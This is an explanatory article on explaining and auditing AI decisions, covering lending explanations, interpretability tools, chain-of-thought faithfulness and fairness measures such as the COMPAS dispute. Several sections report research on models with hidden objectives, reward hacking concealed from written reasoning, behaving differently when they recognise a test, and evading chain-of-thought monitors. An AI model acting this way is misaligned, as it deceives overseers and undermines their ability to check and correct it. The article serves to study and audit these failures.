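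Contesting a decision is more demanding because the explanation has to include the faulty entry. An applicant who learns that the lender counted a late payment can check whether it happened, even without knowing how much it mattered. But a short list of reasons may omit the error, as in the case of the misreported credit use. The lender also chooses the method, the baseline and the number of reasons, and a model's owner can manipulate explanations so that they look harmless. A full list of the data the lender used may therefore be more helpful for contesting a decision than a ranking of the top reasons.

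Advice on what to change is the easiest explanation to verify, at least for the lender. The lender can enter the altered application into the same model to see whether it passes, then vary the income and debt slightly to check that approval doesn't depend on an exact figure. Neither test requires understanding how the model works internally. But the advice could become worthless if the lender updates the model before the applicant returns with less debt.

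## Can the reasoning of a large language model be read?

A lender might also give an applicant's bank statements and covering letter to a large language model and ask for a recommendation. LIME could estimate which words in the letter mattered most, but it would not show the steps that led from the documents to a refusal. Researchers look for those steps in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, and in the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Reading activations requires white-box access, the ability to inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Anyone can read the written reasoning if the developer displays it.

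### Why one neuron rarely has one meaning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and the layers in between contain neurons that transform the information at each token. Many of these neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard for researchers to label each one with a single concept. Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image-recognition network that became active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

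The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. Suppose a layer has four neurons but has to represent six concepts, including "debt" and "Texas". Four neurons form six pairs, so each concept can have its own pair. Neurons 1 and 2 might be active for debt, and neurons 1 and 3 for Texas. Neuron 1 is then active for both, and for a third concept, so nobody can label it with one word. This works only when few concepts occur together. If all four neurons are active, the text could contain any of three combinations of two concepts.

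### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It describes a layer's activity as a sum of *features*, each of which is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and it has many more features than the layer has neurons:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *d*ᵢ is the pattern of feature *i*, *fᵢ* is how active that feature is (zero or more), and *b* is a constant. Training looks for the patterns that minimise

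‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term of the training loss is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real activity *x* and the autoencoder's version of it. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are active at once. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could simply copy the activity neuron by neuron, which would explain nothing.

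In the four-neuron layer, neurons 1 and 2 each have an activity of 1 when the text is about debt. Two features that each copy one neuron would reproduce this with a penalty of 2*λ*. A single "debt" feature, whose pattern covers both neurons and has length 1, reproduces it with an activity of about 1.41, so the penalty is only about 1.41*λ*. The penalty therefore makes training favour the feature that corresponds to the concept.

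In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder predicts the neurons' output from the information that reaches them, so it can replace them. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is trained with a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, but its penalty levels off as a feature becomes more active. The largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

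Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, and the labels can be wrong. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May describes two features that seemed to represent the colour green and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red". Suppressing the other, which turned out to be about the numerical codes programmers use for colours, changed nothing. In ten groups of similar-looking features, a language model given the usual descriptions did only slightly better than chance at picking the one that affected the answer, and somewhat better when also shown which later features each candidate feeds into. The researchers chose these groups to be hard, but anyone auditing a model for a particular kind of misconduct is likely to meet many similar-looking features too.

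Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with the word "during". They expected to find a feature for producing that word, but no feature was active on all twelve prompts.

### How the model got from Dallas to Austin

Ameisen and colleagues draw an *attribution graph* to find out how features interact on a given prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activity times the weight that connects them. The strengths of a feature's incoming arrows add up to its total input, much as the terms of the lender's logistic regression add up to *z*. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers delete the nodes with little influence on the output. They can usually remove nine out of ten nodes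 and lose about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out the state first. The graph suggested the following steps:

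1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital.
3. These and the Texas features together activate features that promote the word "Austin".

There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

A graph of this kind is a hypothesis about the model, because it describes the transcoder's imitation of it. The researchers tested the hypothesis by changing the activity of the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then took the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland and substituted them for the Texas features in the original prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence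 than a plausible saliency map, because the researchers predicted how the output would change and then produced that change by intervening in the model.

Much of the computation remained unexplained. The transcoder's reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged over the layers, was 21.7 per cent. The graphs represent this error as "error nodes", which influence other nodes but which nobody can interpret. The remaining 78 per cent is only partly understood, because some of its features have vague or mistaken labels. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

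The graphs also don't show what determines which tokens the attention layers take information from. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model three options for the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose (B), 1945. According to the graph, it answered B because a feature marked the text after "(B)", but the graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A lender that asks a model to choose between "approve" and "refuse" could easily get an explanation that also omits why the model favored one option.

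Anyone can apply circuit tracing to models with published weights, using software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). For a closed model, only the developer and anyone it gives access to can do so.

### Searching for an objective that someone put there

Researchers rarely know what they should find inside a model. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, created a case where they did know. During training, developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about systematic errors in reward models' scoring, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also exploited errors that were described in the documents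 but not covered in this second stage of training, such as a supposed preference for poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. It had apparently learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams who did not know about the objective then investigated the model. Three could inspect its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed. The exercise can't establish how much access to the weights helped on its own, because only one team lacked it and that team also lacked the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the interpretability tools in such experiments worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training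 data. That would be a problem with a real model, where the relevant data might be extremely rare or nonexistent.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with a transcoder. One feature, which represented the invented scoring errors, was active in all 100 short exchanges formatted as a conversation with a user, but in only one of 100 when the same questions appeared without that formatting. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would start an extra verse about its poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. But the model, which had been trained to recommend chocolate, did so mostly through a separate mechanism tied to recipes. So even an objective that researchers had deliberately created did not produce all the relevant behaviour through a single mechanism.

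### Translating activity into sentences

Features and graphs need trained people to interpret them. Anthropic's newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, produces sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct *h*. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

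‖*h* − reconstruction(description)‖²

Omitting something important from a description makes the reconstruction worse, so the first copy learns to include it. The finished tools accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, whereas always guessing the average would account for none of it.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by first training both on ordinary summaries of text and then penalising descriptions that drift too far from normal language. The descriptions still contain false claims. One, for example, referred to a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. The researchers found that the general theme of such claims was usually right but the details were wrong, so they look for themes that recur over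 several tokens and then check them by other means.

One such check used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the tool's description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended its next line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced that line, though not the whole plan.

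Researchers also used the tool to work out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker long before it wrote a foreign word. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question but not the answer into English.

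Anthropic repeated the search for the hidden objective with automated auditors that could not see the training data that had produced it. Although the objective was certainly there, the auditors found it only 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new tool, and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The new tool also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it over every token of a long transcript would take too much computation.

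Another tool, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), avoids free description and instead lists the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point, including some that never appear in its output. It finds them by measuring how small changes in a layer's activity affect the model's later output, averaged over many texts. The October edition of *Circuits Updates* reports a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, mainly by discarding measurements dominated by noise.

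Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a model to write example texts that strongly activate a given pattern. Anyone with white-box access can check an example, rather than trust it, by running it through the original model and measuring how strongly it activates the pattern. Feng's model activated 89 per cent of the sparse-autoencoder features that it had not seen in training. An example can pass this check without showing what the pattern is for, as happened with the two "green" features.

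### When the written reasons are not the real ones

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps are the easiest evidence of a model's reasoning to read, and writing them usually improves the answer. But a model learns to write explanations partly by imitating human ones, and it may not have computed its answer in the way its explanation describes.

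In a simple example, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92, another computed from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

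That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written before an answer can be equally misleading. The researchers gave the same model a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out internally, and ended with multiplying by 5. They mentioned that a person had got 4 as the result. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and the attribution graph indicated that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. Someone reading the steps would think the model had independently confirmed the person's result.

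Tracing each answer like this is slow, so researchers more often test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The lender could run the same test by adding a note that the branch manager would refuse this applicant. If the recommendation changes from "approve" to "refuse" but the written reasons mention only debt, they leave out the deciding factor.

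In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. One hint implied that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. An overseer would particularly want to know about this, but Claude mentioned it 41 per cent of the time and R1 only 19 per cent.

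The same researchers trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in most of the settings their chains of thought mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time, so someone who read only the chains of thought would have missed almost all of the cheating.

These rates come from older models, and the measurements from 2026 use different methods. Anthropic applied its natural language autoencoder to safety tests of Claude models and looked for signs that a model was treating the situation as a test. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while programming, the autoencoder's descriptions contained such signs 16 per cent of the time, although the model's own writing never did. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems and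 less than 1 per cent in real conversations. The large difference between tests and real conversations suggests that the tool detects something real, although nobody can check an individual case against a known answer. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend partly on the model recognising that it is being tested.

Newer models seem to depend less on writing down their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. It warns that some of the most useful ways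 of monitoring could get worse as AI develops.

### When written reasoning is more informative

When a prompt includes a hint, the model can copy the suggested answer in one step without written reasoning, so the text it writes need not mention the hint. A long calculation can require written reasoning, because a model has a fixed number of layers and can do only so much work before it produces the next token. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. That text is part of the computation, so it can't easily be irrelevant to the answer.

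Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They made harmful tasks hard enough that the models could not do them without writing out their reasoning. The models could learn to hide their intentions from a monitor, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against that monitor.

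This makes a chain of thought more useful for some questions about the loan than for others. If the model has to add up a year of irregular income from the bank statements, it will probably write down the monthly figures, and an officer can check them. But it can mark an applicant down because of a postcode or a manager's remark without needing intermediate steps, so the written reasons are least dependable for the influences that a refused applicant might suspect. The lender can test for these by changing the postcode or removing the remark and running the model again.

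Two developments could weaken the argument from necessity. As models manage more steps internally, fewer tasks will require them to write anything down, and Lindsey's report on Mythos 5.2 suggests that this is already happening. Developers can also make written reasoning less reliable as evidence if they penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, because it may learn to leave them out and still act on them. The model with the hidden objective had learned in much the same way not to mention reward models.

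### Whether the inside of a model will become readable

Cammarata thinks the field was wrong about superposition. He argues that what looked like an arbitrary mixture of concepts was mostly a less troubling kind of generalisation. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without an autoencoder that introduces its own errors. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in language models are active on few inputs, that short descriptions can cover what they do, and that people can predict when they will be active. Some neurons still have more than one role, such as one that responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

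Others doubt that a full account is a realistic goal. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful requests against a much simpler tool, a linear probe, which is essentially a logistic regression on a model's activations. The probe did better, especially on requests unlike those in its training data, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. By December the team had abandoned the goal of reverse-engineering whole models, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) its members argue for working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring whether the methods help.

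Anthropic's team also changed course a year later. According to Lindsey, it wants to catch misconduct as it happens and predict how training will affect a model, as well as explaining past misconduct. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but work on translating its activity into text is making progress. Anthropic already uses such tools in the monitors it runs on its models, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

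Neither team has shown that models are unreadable in principle, and they chose their priorities partly because the safety problems have become urgent. Even if neurons were readable, researchers would have to work out how they combine, and attribution graphs show how hard that is. When Ameisen and colleagues altered a feature, the graph predicted the effects fairly well in the next few layers but much less well in distant ones, because small errors accumulated. If graphs built directly from neurons could predict distant effects in a large model, that would be good evidence for the optimists.

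Finding a problem inside a model is currently stronger evidence than finding none. Researchers who find signs of a hidden objective can confirm it by suppressing the relevant features and observing the behaviour, but if they find nothing, their tools may have missed the problem. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if their methods found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

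## Can a model be shown to be unbiased?

Researchers can look for bias without reading a model's internals, by comparing its outputs and errors for different groups of people. But they can make this comparison in several ways, and a model that is unbiased by one measure may be biased by another. A lender that calls its model unbiased therefore has to say which measure it used and which groups it compared.

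### How bias gets into a model

Some bias comes from the records a model learns from. A lender that has rarely lent to some group has few records of its members, so the model may predict their behaviour badly. The records can also misstate what happened. Suppose one branch gives customers longer than another to catch up on late payments before recording a default. The model will learn to rate the stricter branch's customers as riskier, even if they pay just as reliably. COMPAS, the American program that predicts reoffending, has a similar problem, because court records show whom the police arrested again rather than who committed another crime.

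Developers can also introduce bias through their choice of what to predict. A credit card company might train its model to predict profit instead of repayment. The model would then favour people who carry debt for years and pay a lot of interest, and so would favour any group that does this more often than others.

Deleting race or sex from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other inputs can act as proxies that carry information about the deleted attribute. The loan model has no input for race, but if most people in the higher-risk postcode belong to one ethnic group, the postcode weight mainly affects that group. Even without the postcode, a model with many inputs can often infer the same information from the rest. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line to anonymous résumés, naming an alumni network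 at either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. This was enough to bias the hiring decisions of large language models.

Ignoring an attribute such as sex can create bias. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a study of defendants in Broward County, Florida, reports that 47.5 per cent of the women COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2 per cent of the men. The same rating therefore overstated women's risk compared with men's. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, offered a separate version for women, but the county didn't use it.

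### Three measures of bias

Suppose a lender refuses every applicant its model flags as risky, and wants to compare groups A and B. Below, P(flagged | A) means the share of group A that the model flags, and the other expressions work the same way.

- **Equal selection rates:** P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B). The model flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** P(flagged | would repay, A) = P(flagged | would repay, B), and P(not flagged | would default, A) = P(not flagged | would default, B). The model wrongly flags the same share of reliable payers in each group, and misses the same share of defaulters.
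- **Equal meaning of a score:** P(would default | score *s*, A) = P(would default | score *s*, B) for every score *s*. Statisticians call this calibration. If the model only flags people or doesn't, the corresponding condition is P(would default | flagged, A) = P(would default | flagged, B), known as predictive parity.

Selection rates can be equal regardless of who would repay. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers equal rates suitable for hiring or university admissions, where a law or policy may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The other two measures seem reasonable for lending. The lender wants a score to mean the same thing whoever the applicant is, and an applicant who would repay wants the same chance of a loan as reliable payers in other groups.

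### Why a lender can't satisfy all of them

Equal error rates and equal meaning conflict if the groups default at different rates and the model makes mistakes. Take 1,000 applicants from each group, of whom 500 in group A and 300 in group B would default. In both groups, the model flags 70 per cent of the defaulters, and 70 per cent of the people it flags would default:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
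| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Defaulters flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Reliable payers flagged | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (13%) |

Flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both groups, but a reliable payer in group A is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in the other group. The selection rates also differ, at 50 and 30 per cent.

This follows from arithmetic and not from anything peculiar to the model. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share who would default. Let FNR be the share of defaulters the model misses, and PPV the share of flagged people who would default. In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) defaulters. For each of them, it also flags (1 − PPV) / PPV reliable payers. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the number of reliable payers, *N* × (1 − *p*), gives the false positive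 rate:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova uses this equation to prove the conflict. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the model never flags a reliable payer. In the example, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 1 for group A and about 0.43 for group B, which accounts for the whole difference between their false positive rates of 30 and 13 per cent.

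The lender could equalise the error rates by also flagging 30 per cent of group B's reliable payers. It would then refuse 120 more people who would have repaid, without helping anyone in group A. A flag would mean something different in each group, since only half of the flagged people in group B would default. If the lender were more lenient with group A instead, the model would miss more of that group's defaulters.

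Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for models that give each person a probability. In place of equal error rates, they require reliable payers to have the same average score in both groups, say *x*, and defaulters to have the same average score, say *y*. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate:

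(1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*, and therefore *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

Since *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, this can hold for two different values of *p* only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the model predicts perfectly who will default. Otherwise, the base rates must be equal. Even satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to a loan officer's estimates.

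More accurate models reduce the conflict. If both 70 per cent figures in the example rose to 95 per cent, the model would wrongly flag 5 per cent of group A's reliable payers and 2 per cent of group B's.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Researchers proved these results after a public argument about COMPAS in 2016. ProPublica, an American news organisation, had obtained two years of scores from Broward County through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted 5 and above as higher risk, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its tables give these figures:

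| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the unequal error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe rejected this in *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, equivant, and argued that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for Black and white defendants. Another reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, called ProPublica's statistics faulty. ProPublica answered by quoting the view that a score might be unbiased from the sentencing judge's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

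The two sides were using different measures, and both sets of figures could be right. Because the base rates differed, a rating that meant the same for both groups had to produce unequal error rates. Some imbalance was therefore unavoidable, but that doesn't mean courts should accept its consequences. Chouldechova calculates the effect of giving longer sentences to defendants with higher ratings. If a higher rating added one year, for example, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than White defendants.

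The base rates are also open to question. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing. A given COMPAS score could then correspond to the same chance of arrest in both groups, but overstate how often Black defendants commit new crimes.

The figures also depend on the sample. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting this lowers the share of defendants rated higher-risk who reoffended, but hardly changes the error rates, because ProPublica calculated those separately for people who reoffended and people who didn't.

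### One language model, three different results

Studies of language models usually measure bias differently, because the loan applications are invented and there is no record of who would have repaid. Researchers send the model pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of race or sex, such as the name, and check whether its answers differ. The method comes from experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers.

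The results vary so much that the same model can look biased against minorities, biased towards them, or unbiased. Three studies from 2026 tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024:

- Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave it 24,024 pairs of job applications with typically Black or typically White names. It recommended interviewing the Black-named candidates 3.01 percentage points more often.
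- Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave it 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that also differed only in the name. It treated the two groups alike.
- Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave it real mortgage applications without names and changed only the neighbourhood. It refused applicants from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents about 12 points more often on average.

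The third study comes closest to the postcode problem. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 applications that lenders had refused and paired each neighbourhood with a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where the model refused 54.7 per cent of applications, against 34.0 per cent when the same applicants appeared to live in White neighbourhoods. However, the prompt stated each neighbourhood's minority share, which an ordinary postcode doesn't include. It also left out credit scores, which the second study included, so the model may have relied more on the neighbourhood because it had less information about the applicant.

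Agarwal and colleagues also tested three other small models. Mistral-7B refused applicants from the two kinds of neighbourhood almost equally often, but gave them different reasons. Among applicants it refused in both versions, it cited the uninformative reason "other" for 51.3 per cent when they were placed in New York's Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7 per cent when they were placed in White ones. A lender that checked only the decisions would have missed this. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably work. Explicitly telling Llama to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

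### Small gaps, reversed gaps and no gaps

Many recent studies of hiring find that models prefer women and minorities. Of the 14 models that Gao, Jiang and Yan tested, only GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names. Its gap was 2.12 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among large American employers. The newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names. GPT-3.5 also preferred men by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models preferred women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved models closer to neutrality, but they had only one model from 2023 to compare the newer ones with. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Rozado in which nearly all of the 22 models tested preferred women across 70 professions.

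Karvonen and Marks found bias in the same direction, and showed that it can depend on how realistic the test is. Several leading models of 2025 showed little bias in simple tests. When the researchers added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications that didn't reveal the bias.

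A model might favour women when choosing candidates for interview and still estimate lower salaries for them. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. But the versions also described the candidates differently, and a man might be "decisive" where a woman was "empathetic". The researchers separated the effect of these descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns in four of the models. The name, title and pronouns alone raised men's estimates in three models acting as an ordinary recruiter and in one acting as a senior recruiter.

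*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports the most careful null result. It tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2. A candidate's place in the list affected the ranking at least as much as race or sex appeared to.

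Vohra and Ravikiran also found a weakness in the usual test. When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models always ranked them equal, but when asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of bias 89 per cent of the time. That figure fell to 2 per cent when the applications also differed in quality. Equal rankings from a model that can identify the test do not show whether it has a preference, so the researchers based their ranking results on the applications that differed in quality.

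### What black-box tests can establish

All these studies used black-box access, meaning the researchers could have got their results just by sending the models inputs and reading the outputs. This is enough to show that a model is biased in a particular way. If changing only the neighbourhood reverses a refusal in hundreds of cases, the neighbourhood affects the model's decisions, however the model works internally.

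Showing that a model is unbiased is harder, because a test can only put an upper limit on the bias. Tripathy and Buckmann found approval rates of 27.27 per cent for White names and 27.13 per cent for Black names in their main model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. The two versions of an application got different decisions in only 22 of 1,500 pairs. With so few disagreements, a rough calculation puts the true gap between about half a percentage point in favour of Black names and three quarters of a point in favour of White ones. This is strong evidence that the model treats such names nearly alike on such applications, but it provides little evidence about neighbourhoods, or about another prompt or model.

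A model can also pass a name test and fail the measures defined above. The loan model would pass because names aren't among its inputs, but it could still refuse a much larger share of reliable payers in one group than in another. The lender can't check this directly because it doesn't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid. It could estimate the false positive rate by lending to a random sample of flagged applicants, though some of them would default.

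A model usually can't be unbiased in every sense, but a lender with repayment data can support a narrower claim, such as "among last year's applicants, men and women who scored 20 per cent repaid at rates within one percentage point of each other". Outsiders also need a way to confirm that the lender tested the same model it uses.

### What the inside of a model adds

White-box tests can reveal a sensitivity that ordinary inputs don't trigger. Gemma-3 treated Black-named and White-named applications alike, but Tripathy and Buckmann found a difference between its activations for the two groups. The difference grew from layer to layer and almost vanished in the last. They amplified it up to 40 times and added it to the middle layers while the model processed 32 approved White-named applications. Nearly all the approvals turned into refusals. Pushing refused Black-named applications in the opposite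 direction rarely produced approvals. In another model, Qwen2.5, approvals of Black-named applicants changed most easily.

This result suggests that Gemma-3 retains information about race that a later change could bring into its decisions. It doesn't show that the model discriminates in practice, because amplifying a difference 40 times is far from normal operation. The researchers brought race into its decisions by training just 5,888 added weights in the 12-billion-weight model, which then approved far fewer Black-named applicants. A lender should therefore repeat its tests whenever it retrains a model or changes the instructions. It can't rely on inspection to find the problem, since sparse autoencoders identified no features for race in Gemma-3.

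Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, removed all explicit signs of sex or race from applicants' profiles and then varied the models' internal representations of these attributes. In tasks that included credit scoring, the models' predictions depended substantially on the attributes, even where swapping words in the input had suggested little bias. Changing the input in a different way later revealed some of the bias that the word swaps had missed. Auditors can thus use white-box tests to decide where to look, then confirm what they find by ordinary testing.

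Access to the internals may also help developers reduce bias. Karvonen and Marks located the directions for race and sex in a model's activations, and moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 per cent in every test, including the one with college names. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with a smaller model, reducing its bias by 37 to 57 per cent. The model's representation of race also changed with the format of the prompt, so a correction for one format might not work with another.

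### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

To compare groups of real applicants, a lender has to know who belongs to them. US lenders generally lack data on race for loans other than mortgages, which, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), considerably hinders both their own compliance officers and regulators. They often guess instead, using a method called BISG that combines an applicant's surname and address with census data:

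P(race | surname, place) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Guessing people's race from their surname and address assumes that the two are unrelated among people of the same race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) points out that relatives often share a surname and live near each other. More seriously, errors in these guesses are often related to the outcome the auditor wants to study, so even a method that guesses most people's race correctly can give a misleading picture of bias.

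For example, an auditor might count people as Black only if the estimated probability is above 80 per cent. This would mostly select people in highly segregated neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are also poorer, their Black residents will be refused more often than other Black applicants, and the auditor will overestimate the racial gap in refusals. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found such an overestimate in mortgage data, and its size depended on the cut-off.

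Paired tests avoid this difficulty because the researcher decides which group each application represents, but the model may not detect that group. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind each version of a résumé. The models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48 per cent of the time and the White versions 8 per cent. White-box methods can also use invented texts to find a direction for race. But a lender still needs to know real applicants' race and whether they repaid to learn whether a model's use of that direction harms them.

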